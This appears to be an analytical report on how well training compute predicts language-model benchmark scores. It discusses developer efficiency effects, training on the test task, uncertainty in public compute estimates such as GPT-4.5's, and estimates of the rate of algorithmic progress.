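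Epoch AI's data table for an earlier version of the analysis, which covers models from 2023 and 2024, shows wide scatter in the relationship between compute and scores. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On MATH Level 5, DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 46% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 45%, although Llama used about 21 times as much compute. Some low scores have little to do with scientific ability. Yi-1.5-34B scored 6% on GPQA Diamond, far below the score expected from guessing, and Denain attributes such results to models failing to format their answers correctly.

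The scores are so scattered that the slope depends on how the line is fitted. For the 14 models in the table with at least 10^24 FLOP and a GPQA Diamond score, an ordinary straight line rises by only about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an R² of 0.10. If the line has to start at the chance level of 25% at 10^24 FLOP, it rises by about 14 points. These figures are a reason not to use the 12-point estimate as a precise conversion rate, but they don't refute it, because Denain's analysis also includes later models.

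The sample also lacks many of the strongest models. Only 20 of the 48 GPQA Diamond entries in the table have a compute figure. Figures are missing for the five highest-scoring models, which are two OpenAI reasoning models, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with scores from 56% to 70%. The best model with a known figure is Llama 3.1 405B, at 51%. Leaving out the top five could make the slope too low or too high, depending on how much compute they used. If they used about as much as Llama 3.1 405B, the full data would show more scatter at the top of the range than the published trend does.

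### Fitting the Epoch Capabilities Index to compute

A composite index should be less noisy than one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to compute with the formula:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the training recipe. The estimates of k are 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A single line fitted to all the models with compute estimates gives a k of 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.24.

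Multiplying k by 2.3 gives the gain per tenfold increase in compute, which is 0.28 to 0.46 units within the three families and 0.51 units for all models together. On the published index's scale, the average gain within families is roughly 9 to 11 points, and the gain for all models together is roughly 12 to 15 points. The ranges in points reflect uncertainty about which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two models that fix the index's scale, to use for the conversion.

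The slope for all models is higher because models with more compute also tend to have better recipes. The researchers acknowledge this bias, and in a separate regression they added release date as a second predictor. Those results imply a k of about 0.12, little more than half the estimate without dates. They don't treat this as a clean correction, because compute has grown as recipes have improved, and a regression can't reliably separate their effects.

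Comparing models within one family avoids most of this problem, but each of the three slopes is based on only four models. The researchers are also unsure why Llama 3.1 has such a low slope. Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones, which may have contributed by raising their scores and flattening the line.

These estimates date from December 2025, before GPT-6 Astra, which led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Newer models won't necessarily make the fit more precise. A reply in the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* suggests that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. It adds that Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models, so benchmark coverage of small models is patchier. Researchers therefore tend to have fewer scores for the small open models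 whose compute they can calculate than for models whose compute they don't know.

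## Why models trained with similar compute score differently

Yi-6B scored 37 points higher than OPT-66B on MMLU, although it used only about one and a half times as much training compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to explain gaps like this across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided the differences in MMLU-Pro scores among training compute, progress shared by the whole field, lasting advantages of particular developers, and factors specific to individual models. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

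Most of their data comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the leaderboard closed in March 2025 because its six benchmarks didn't cover the reasoning and agentic skills that newer models were gaining. The results therefore describe an earlier generation of models.

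### From developer effects to compute factors

Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The study first rescaled the scores to remove the marks that guessing earns, and calculated compute, C, with the 6ND rule. The period effect compares models from October 2023 to June 2024, and from July 2024 to March 2025, with models from the year before October 2023. Each of ten major developers has its own effect, measured against a reference group of small developers, and the model effect is whatever remains.

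The slope, β, is 0.789, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds when the developer and period stay the same. This slope makes it possible to express any other effect as a compute factor, M, which is how many times more compute the reference group would need for the same score. Adding an effect to the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying C by M if β × log₁₀(M) equals the effect, so:

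M = 10^(effect/β)

Microsoft's effect is 1.407, so a small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute, or 10^(1.407/0.789), to reach the same score. Applying the same formula to the latest period's effect, 0.692, gives a factor of 7.5 for shared progress since the first period. The last column of the table below shows how each factor changes if the developer effect is one standard error lower or higher.

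| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Compute factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61 | 50–76 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60 | 47–78 |
| 01.AI (Yi) | 1.071 | 23 | 14–36 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 1.5–118 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 1.4–79 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | 1.3–60 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7 | 4–12 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | 3.5–11 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5 | 2.1–11 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 1.2–4.4 |

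The ranges for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are too wide to rank these developers. All their models in the sample are large, so comparing these developers with small ones means extending the fitted line a long way, and a small error in the slope causes a large error in the estimated developer effect. The ranges for Nvidia and Microsoft are probably too narrow, because standard errors clustered by developer are unreliable for an effect that applies to only one developer. These ranges also leave out uncertainty in the slope. With Microsoft's effect held at 1.407, moving the slope by one standard error (0.192) in either direction changes the factor from 60 to 27 or 227.

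Using a single factor per developer also means assuming that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Other work by Mertens and Thompson's research group, MIT FutureTech, is evidence against this. *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, which summarises that work, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to innovations that save a larger proportion of compute as scale increases.

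### How much of the variation each source explains

Some developers train much larger models than others, so compute and developer explain some of the same differences in scores. Mertens and colleagues divide the credit with a Shapley decomposition, which averages what each factor adds to R² over every order in which the factors could enter the regression. Suppose that compute alone gives an R² of 0.40, developer alone gives 0.25 and both together give 0.50 (invented figures). Compute adds 0.40 if it enters first and 0.25 if it enters last, so its share is the average, 0.325. Developer adds 0.25 if it enters first and 0.10 if it enters last, so its share is 0.175, and the two shares add up to 0.50. The method divides credit for the fit fairly, but it can't determine which factor caused the part they both explain.

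Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Developer effects and shared progress over time together explain about 21%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains about 45%. The study also splits those 122 into higher- and lower-compute halves. Across all these samples, developer effects explain 14–34% of the variation, shared progress 3–10% and model-specific differences 32–47%.

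Even models from the same company differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into score. Once the effects of compute, developer and release period are removed, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency among the major developers' models is 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. The gap is about 1.27 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 30% to 60%. If the model-specific effects roughly follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is equivalent to a factor of about four in compute. An estimate based on a model's compute, developer and release period would still typically be wrong by about that much.

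On MATH Level 5, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold, so one standard deviation is a factor of nearly eight. Shared progress was also higher, at 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers deliberately trained for mathematics. Training compute is therefore a weaker guide to a skill that developers can target than to performance on a broad exam.

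### Why scale accounts for most of the rise at the top

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. They compared the highest-scoring models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. After rescaling to correct for guessing, the scores were 30.2% and 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds.

| Source of the change | Contribution (log-odds) |
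|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer (Meta to OpenAI) | +0.3 |
| Model-specific | −1.3 |

The contributions add up to 2.6 instead of 2.5 because of rounding. The compute figures are 10^23.9 FLOP for Llama 2 70B and 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure is a doubtful outside estimate, about eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run. The two figures differ by 3.7 powers of ten, and 3.7 × 0.789 is 2.9.

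About two-thirds of the −1.3, in log-odds, comes from Llama 2 70B scoring higher than predicted for its compute, and the rest comes from GPT-4.5 scoring lower. The published coefficients predict a score of about 15% for Llama 2 70B, half its actual score, and about 90% for GPT-4.5, which scored 85%.

Scale can explain a third of the variation among all 809 models and still account for most of this rise, because many pairs of those models have similar compute, while these two are near opposite ends of the range. When two models have equal compute, the whole difference in score comes from something else. A tenfold difference in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which the 1.27 gap between efficient and inefficient models can easily outweigh. A 5,000-fold difference adds 2.9, and differences in recipe don't automatically grow to match.

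The percentages for the frontier also depend on a choice of starting point. Mertens and colleagues report that compute's share of the top model's performance rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of each model's performance measured from a starting point, not shares of the improvement between the two models. Their coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is about 10^18 FLOP, the compute of a tiny model. Starting at 10^21 FLOP would give about 62% and 84%. The contributions in log-odds don't depend on this choice, so they are the better summary.

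Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from the same outside source as GPT-4.5's. DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model of the last period, with a score of 73.2%, and compute contributed +1.5. But they list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which fits a count of all its parameters, though only about one-eighteenth are active for each token. Counting only active parameters would cut compute's contribution to about +0.5, out of a rise of 1.8 in log-odds between the two scores. The parts of the published breakdown also add up to 1.2, not the stated total of 2.5. This check therefore gives little support to the claim that scale accounts for most of the rise.

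Compute had the opposite role for small, efficient models. Google's Flan-UL2 reached a rescaled score of 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. The drop in compute lowered the log-odds of the score by 1.4, while shared progress raised them by 0.7 and the change of developer raised them by 0.8. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed to score above 15% fell by a factor of about 8,000.

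### What a developer effect can hide

A developer effect is an average difference in score between developers that compute and release period don't explain. It may come from a better training method, but it also includes the effects of any error in the compute figures and any advantage that applies only to the test.

Uncounted compute may explain part of the two largest factors, Microsoft's and Nvidia's. The 6ND rule leaves out the compute that went into the model-written text Microsoft used for its Phi models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a larger model and retraining what was left, and its listed 10^21.4 FLOP is about what the retraining alone would take. In both cases, some of the capability came from earlier training runs. Overcounting may explain DeepSeek's low factor, since listing DeepSeek-V3 by its total parameters makes the company look less efficient than it was.

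Models trained with similar compute may also score differently because some were trained on the kind of task a benchmark uses, such as multiple-choice questions, though not on the benchmark's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined this effect in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

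The researchers then trained every model on the same additional examples for each benchmark before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. This took very little compute compared with pre-training. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. Older models had improved a lot and newer ones much less, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar training.

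The extra practice also shrank the differences between model families. Beforehand, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, scored no better than chance on either test. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same trend with compute. Among the older models, the R² of a straight line relating MMLU scores to log compute rose from 0.63 to 0.95 after 64,000 practice examples. Much of the variation among models with similar compute had come from differences in how well prepared they were for multiple-choice questions.

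Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the format of the test. In a "cloze" version of MMLU, the tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer, without showing it a list of lettered options. This change alone cut the gap between newer and older models from 6.8 points to 0.8. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag showed no clear gap in their usual cloze format, but a gap of 11 to 12 points appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. If newer models had simply memorised the questions, their advantage shouldn't have depended so much on the format.

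The explanation is less complete for MMLU-Pro, the benchmark in the 809-model study. The practice questions reduced the gap from 3.6 points to 2.4, and the remaining gap was still statistically significant. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, whereas most of the practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. Practice on ten-option questions might have removed more of the original gap, but they didn't test that.

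The timing is also consistent with training on the test task. In the 809-model regression, the period effect is 0.70 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.69 for the months after that, so all the shared progress appears between the first two periods. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that developers began to mention practices that amount to training on the test task around that time. Steady improvement in training methods should have produced a further rise in the last period. This isn't proof, because the mix of models also changed.

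Developers can get this kind of advantage without adding practice questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to extend the ranking to the whole corpus. A developer who chooses data this way may get higher scores from the same compute, and the gain would appear as efficiency in the regression. The gain is real for a user who wants multiple-choice questions answered, but misleading for anyone estimating what a rival model could do after a little more training.

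Some models stay ahead even when the others are equally familiar with the task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with fine-tuned versions of the same model, which scored 27 points higher on average. The gap almost vanished after the paper used reinforcement learning at test time to make the models equally familiar with the task. But models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, by training them on R1's answers, stayed consistently ahead. Distillation can evidently add ability beyond familiarity with the task, though the smaller model's compute total doesn't include the compute used for the stronger model.

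### Shared base models and independent checks

Many of the 809 entries share a base model. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 leaderboard entries. When they had no separate count for a fine-tuned model, they used its base model's count. Many entries therefore have almost the same compute figure but different scores, which increases the model-specific variation. The sample also contains much less independent information about compute than its size suggests.

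The 809-model regression does not estimate an effect for the base model, so if a small team fine-tuned a Qwen model and the data listed the team as the developer, Qwen's training recipe would raise the score of the reference group. Other studies using the same leaderboard handle shared base models differently. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* covers more than 1,500 models and controls for the base model as a common cause. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) puts a base model and its fine-tuned versions in separate families, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict.

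Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because the data didn't include how much compute those models used while answering. Leaving them out probably makes scale look more important at the frontier than it is. When they were included, the variance shares didn't change, but scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a formal reply to the study or a replication of it. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) repeats the 80–90% figure, but it is the group's own summary. The closest independent check is an earlier paper, *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), in which Liu, Bertsch and colleagues studied 92 open-weight base models, excluding fine-tuned ones. They trained one set of predictors on parameter and token counts alone, and another that could also use details of each model's data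 and design.

Adding details about training data and model design to parameter and token counts reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. For MMLU with five worked examples, always guessing the median score gave an average error of 12.3 points. Using parameters and tokens reduced it to 4.0, and adding the data and design details reduced it only to 3.5. Models trained on more than about 20–25% code tended to do better at programming and worse on language tests, so a developer's apparent efficiency depends partly on which benchmark the researchers choose.

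Differences in recipe seem to matter less in these results than in the 809-model study, partly because there are no fine-tuned models to add scatter. The decision trees that Liu and colleagues used may also hide some of the effect of recipe. Trees can pick out particular combinations of parameters and tokens, and models from one family often have exactly the same token count, so that count can identify the family's recipe. A log-linear formula using the same two inputs had an average error of 8.4 points on MMLU, about twice that of the trees.

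## Errors in public estimates of training compute

Regressions of score on compute treat the compute figures as known, but for many closed models those figures are outsiders' estimates. In a list from mid-2025, Epoch AI named 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It rated only nine of the figures as high-precision. Seven others seem to come from the models' own benchmark scores, and for eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, Epoch AI gave no figure. It also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out.

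### How outsiders estimate compute

If a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts, the 6ND rule gives an estimate with little error. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because an estimate from hardware usually requires a guess at utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 chip-days on V100 chips. A V100 can perform up to 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format, so multiplying by the chip-time and a utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50%, the top of the usual range, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. Not knowing the number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT trained for a week on one V100, but Epoch AI notes that missing details about the arithmetic could change the total by a factor of four.

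Reinforcement learning makes utilisation harder to estimate, because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix uses 1–10% for reinforcement learning. Assuming 40% utilisation for chip-hours that ran at 10% would overstate the compute fourfold.

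When the hardware is secret too, estimates may have to rely on remarks about cost or relative size. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI converts into a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Inflection AI reported training Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so this comes to 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25, enough to put the model on the list, because Inflection-2.5 scored higher on benchmarks than Inflection-2, which had used that much.

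Price and speed are a rougher guide. Larger models tend to cost more to run and to produce text more slowly. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow notes that Epoch AI has used price and speed to approximate the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, lists GPT-4.5's prices as 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output. If GPT-4.5 were 10 to 15 times larger, it would have taken 10 to 15 times GPT-4o's compute with the same number of tokens, but 100 to 225 times as much if tokens had grown in proportion to parameters. Prices also include a profit margin, so even the size ratio is doubtful.

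Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence levels, which correspond to 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. Its guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. Several other estimates are multiples of GPT-4's, so an error in that figure would bias them all in the same direction and wouldn't average out.

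### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

To estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI fits an S-curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. Training methods improve over time, so it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering.

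Epoch AI tested the method by withholding models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the actual figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Qwen2.5-72B was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 but took 7.9 × 10^24. When Epoch AI withheld the whole Llama 3 family, Llama 3 70B was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25 but took 6.3 × 10^24. The method would therefore have placed Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B above the European threshold, though both were below it. Epoch AI did not apply the method to the later Gemini 2.0 Pro, because better training methods would have made the model's compute look larger than it was.

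Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't be evidence that compute predicts scores. Suppose a good training recipe makes a model perform like an average model with four times its compute. Its compute, estimated from the curve relating compute to scores, would then be four times the true value, and the recipe's advantage would disappear from the data. If compute explained half of the variation in scores, and an analyst replaced the compute of half the models with values read off the correct line, R² would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. Epoch AI warns users to exclude such estimates from analyses of benchmarks and compute, and its database records the estimation method so that they can. Inferring compute from one benchmark and then predicting another wouldn't solve the problem, because scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated.

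Researchers also use these figures to study other outcomes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models of different scales change people's political opinions. Its figure for GPT-4o, 3.81 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from Epoch AI, which inferred it from benchmark scores. This isn't circular, because the outcome is persuasion, but it means that for GPT-4o the study relates persuasion to benchmark performance rather than to an independent count of operations.

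### What the totals leave out

Even an exact count depends on which operations it includes. In an essay written with Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the European AI Act. Epoch AI says its own totals include pre-training and post-training but not extras such as generating synthetic data (text written by other models). But the database guide puts fine-tuning in a separate column, so some figures may not cover both stages.

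Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training budget, which the essay calls a relatively extreme case. Even so, counting it would change the estimate of phi-4's training compute by much less than the usual uncertainty in estimates for closed models. Counting the compute used to train GPT-4o, which generated the data, would add far more. The EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation as training compute, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, didn't.

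In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher". A full count of compute would include training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce those outputs, but most policies count only the student's training. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute. A regression that ignored the teacher would make DistilBERT's recipe look about thirty times as efficient as BERT's. Adding all of the teacher's compute to the student's isn't obviously right either, because developers can use one teacher to train many students. Meta, for example, distilled both of its smaller Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth.

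Developers also train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They may generate millions of answers for this purpose, and according to the essay, current rules don't count the compute used for any of this.

Leaving reinforcement learning out of compute estimates used to make little difference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until around September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Since then, according to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training for OpenAI's early o-series models could have used from 1% to 30% as much compute as training the base model. If post-training compute comes to match pre-training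 compute, an estimate that covers only pre-training will be half the true total. Because the omitted share grows with time, leaving it out makes newer models look more efficient than they are.

Experiments and discarded runs are the largest omission by spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

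Whether an estimate of training compute should include experiments depends on what the estimate is for. Experiments help a developer find a better training recipe, but a rival that learns the results can skip most of them. Including experiments can change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-4.5's final training run very likely took more compute than GPT-5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

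### How random errors flatten the slope

Random errors in compute make scores look less responsive to it. Suppose that each estimate of log compute equals the true value plus an error that is unrelated to the true value and to the model's score. In a large sample, a straight-line fit then gives:

observed slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of true log compute, and E is the variance of the error. The errors change a model's apparent compute but not its score, so the same range of scores is spread over a wider range of apparent compute. This flattens the fitted line, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

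A typical error of a factor of two corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.30 in log₁₀ compute, so E is 0.091. In the 809-model study by Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If log₁₀ compute roughly follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.95 and V is about 0.90. The estimated slope is then 91% of the true slope. For models spread evenly over a single tenfold range, V is 0.083 and the estimated slope is 48% of the true slope. R² shrinks by the same proportion, so a true R² of 0.50 in the narrow range would appear as 0.24.

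The table applies the same calculation to Epoch AI's confidence levels to show how much the quality of the estimates matters. It treats each 90% interval as a bell curve on the log scale.

| Confidence level | Typical error (one standard deviation) | Slope kept, wide range (SD 0.95) | Slope kept, single tenfold range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 2 | 91% | 50% |
| Likely | Factor of 4 | 71% | 18% |
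| Speculative | Factor of 8 | 52% | 9% |

A weak correlation between estimated training compute and capability among one year's leading models is hard to interpret, because poor estimates could produce it even if compute mattered a great deal.

Controlling for developer and release period can worsen the attenuation, because it removes some of the real variation in compute and may leave most of the error. This could push the slope in the 809-model study further below its true value. But most of those models are open-weight and have published parameter counts, so the errors in their compute estimates are probably smaller than a factor of two.

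Some errors don't flatten the slope. Suppose someone knows the chip-hours for each run and assumes 40% utilisation for all runs. If actual utilisation varies independently of chip-hours, the error is unrelated to the estimate rather than to the true value. In that case the slope is right on average, although the extra scatter still lowers R².

### The case of GPT-4.5

Published estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about 60. Mertens and colleagues use 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP (10^27.6), from LifeArchitect.ai. Hackenburg and colleagues use about 2.1 × 10^26, which is about 19 times lower. They multiplied Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate by ten because industry insiders had suggested that ratio. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, describing the project as "aiming for another 10x jump", which is consistent with that ratio, though he may not have meant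 only raw compute. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, apparently inferred from benchmark scores.

Estimates of training compute can be checked separately against the hardware used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100's peak speed is just under 10^15 FLOP per second in a 16-bit format, so 30–50% utilisation gives a range from about 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the largest cluster running at full speed for the longest period would reach only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about a third of the figure that Mertens and colleagues use. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP, a quarter of Mertens and colleagues' figure, to continue the growth in compute of earlier GPT models.

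The table below shows the comparison between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 recalculated with each compute estimate. The calculations use the published slope of 0.789 and hold all coefficients fixed, so the contributions of shared progress (+0.7) and the change of developer (+0.3) stay the same. The recalculated figures are not results from any of these studies.

| Source of the GPT-4.5 figure | Training compute (FLOP) | Contribution of scale (log-odds) | Change in model effects (log-odds) |
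|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4.0 × 10^27 | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| Hardware check, high end | 7 × 10^26 | +2.3 | −0.7 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2.1 × 10^26 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| Hardware check, low end | 9 × 10^25 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| Epoch AI, from benchmarks | 6.4 × 10^25 | +1.5 | +0.1 |

With the persuasion study's compute figure, scale accounts for about three-quarters of the 2.5 rise in log-odds, rather than more than 100% of it. GPT-4.5 also no longer looks inefficient, because its predicted score falls from about 90% to 76%, below its actual score of 85%. The last row can't be evidence about how strongly scores depend on compute, because its compute figure was derived from scores.

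Keeping the coefficients fixed is a serious simplification. GPT-4.5 is one of 16 models whose figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. If that source overstated compute for the largest models, the fitted slope is probably too shallow, and refitting with corrected figures would restore part of scale's contribution. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are very uncertain, but report that scale was still the largest source of progress at the frontier when those 16 models were excluded. The probable miscount of DeepSeek-V3's compute makes that result less reliable.

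## Whether the relationship holds over time

A compute threshold written into law stays fixed, while developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Estimates of the yearly drop in compute needed for a given result range from about threefold to sixtyfold. Yet *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that on most benchmarks the best scores at a given amount of compute barely changed from one period to the next. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things over different lengths of time.

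### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a scaling law, which allowed for steady improvement over time, to language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly falls of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Over the whole period, their central estimate is a fall of about 22,000-fold.

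*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts from benchmark scores instead. In its formula, capability = k × ln(C) + b, a better training recipe raises b. The yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability is therefore:

factor = exp(yearly rise in b / k)

Excluding distilled models, b rose by 0.297 a year among models that set a new record for capability. The average k from three Llama families is 0.168, so the factor is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate is very sensitive to k. Using k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, using Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their capability, raises the central estimate to 9.

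The highest figures are for "catch-up" progress, the rate at which later developers need less training compute to reproduce an existing capability. They come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. For each of several capability levels on a composite index, the analysis finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average that weights the levels by the analyst's own judgement falls about 60-fold. The analyst expects a fall of around 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

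A small model may set a record because of distillation, training on the test task or long reasoning before it answers, and one such model is enough to make the trend line steeper. Catch-up progress is therefore the right measure for estimating when a small developer could match last year's leaders, but it is a poor guide to how much the typical developer has improved.

Both kinds of figure can come from the same data. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold shared gain between their first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year. The least compute needed to score above 15% fell much faster, by about 8,000-fold in total when small developers are included.

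| Source | Models | What the rate describes | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, pre-training only | General improvement in predicting text | 2.8-fold (1.8–5.3) |
| Mertens and colleagues | October 2022–March 2025, no reasoning models | Average gain shared by all developers | About 3.5-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Record-setting models, none distilled | Recipes of the most capable models | 6-fold (1–50) |
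| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the highest b, none distilled | Most efficient recipes | 9-fold (3–40) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, including post-training | Cheapest model to reach a given score | 16- to 60-fold |

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error ranges. Fitting a line through a handful of record-setting models can give absurd results, in one case 30,000-fold a year. Some more elaborate statistical models assume that every developer's methods are equally good at any given date, and Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

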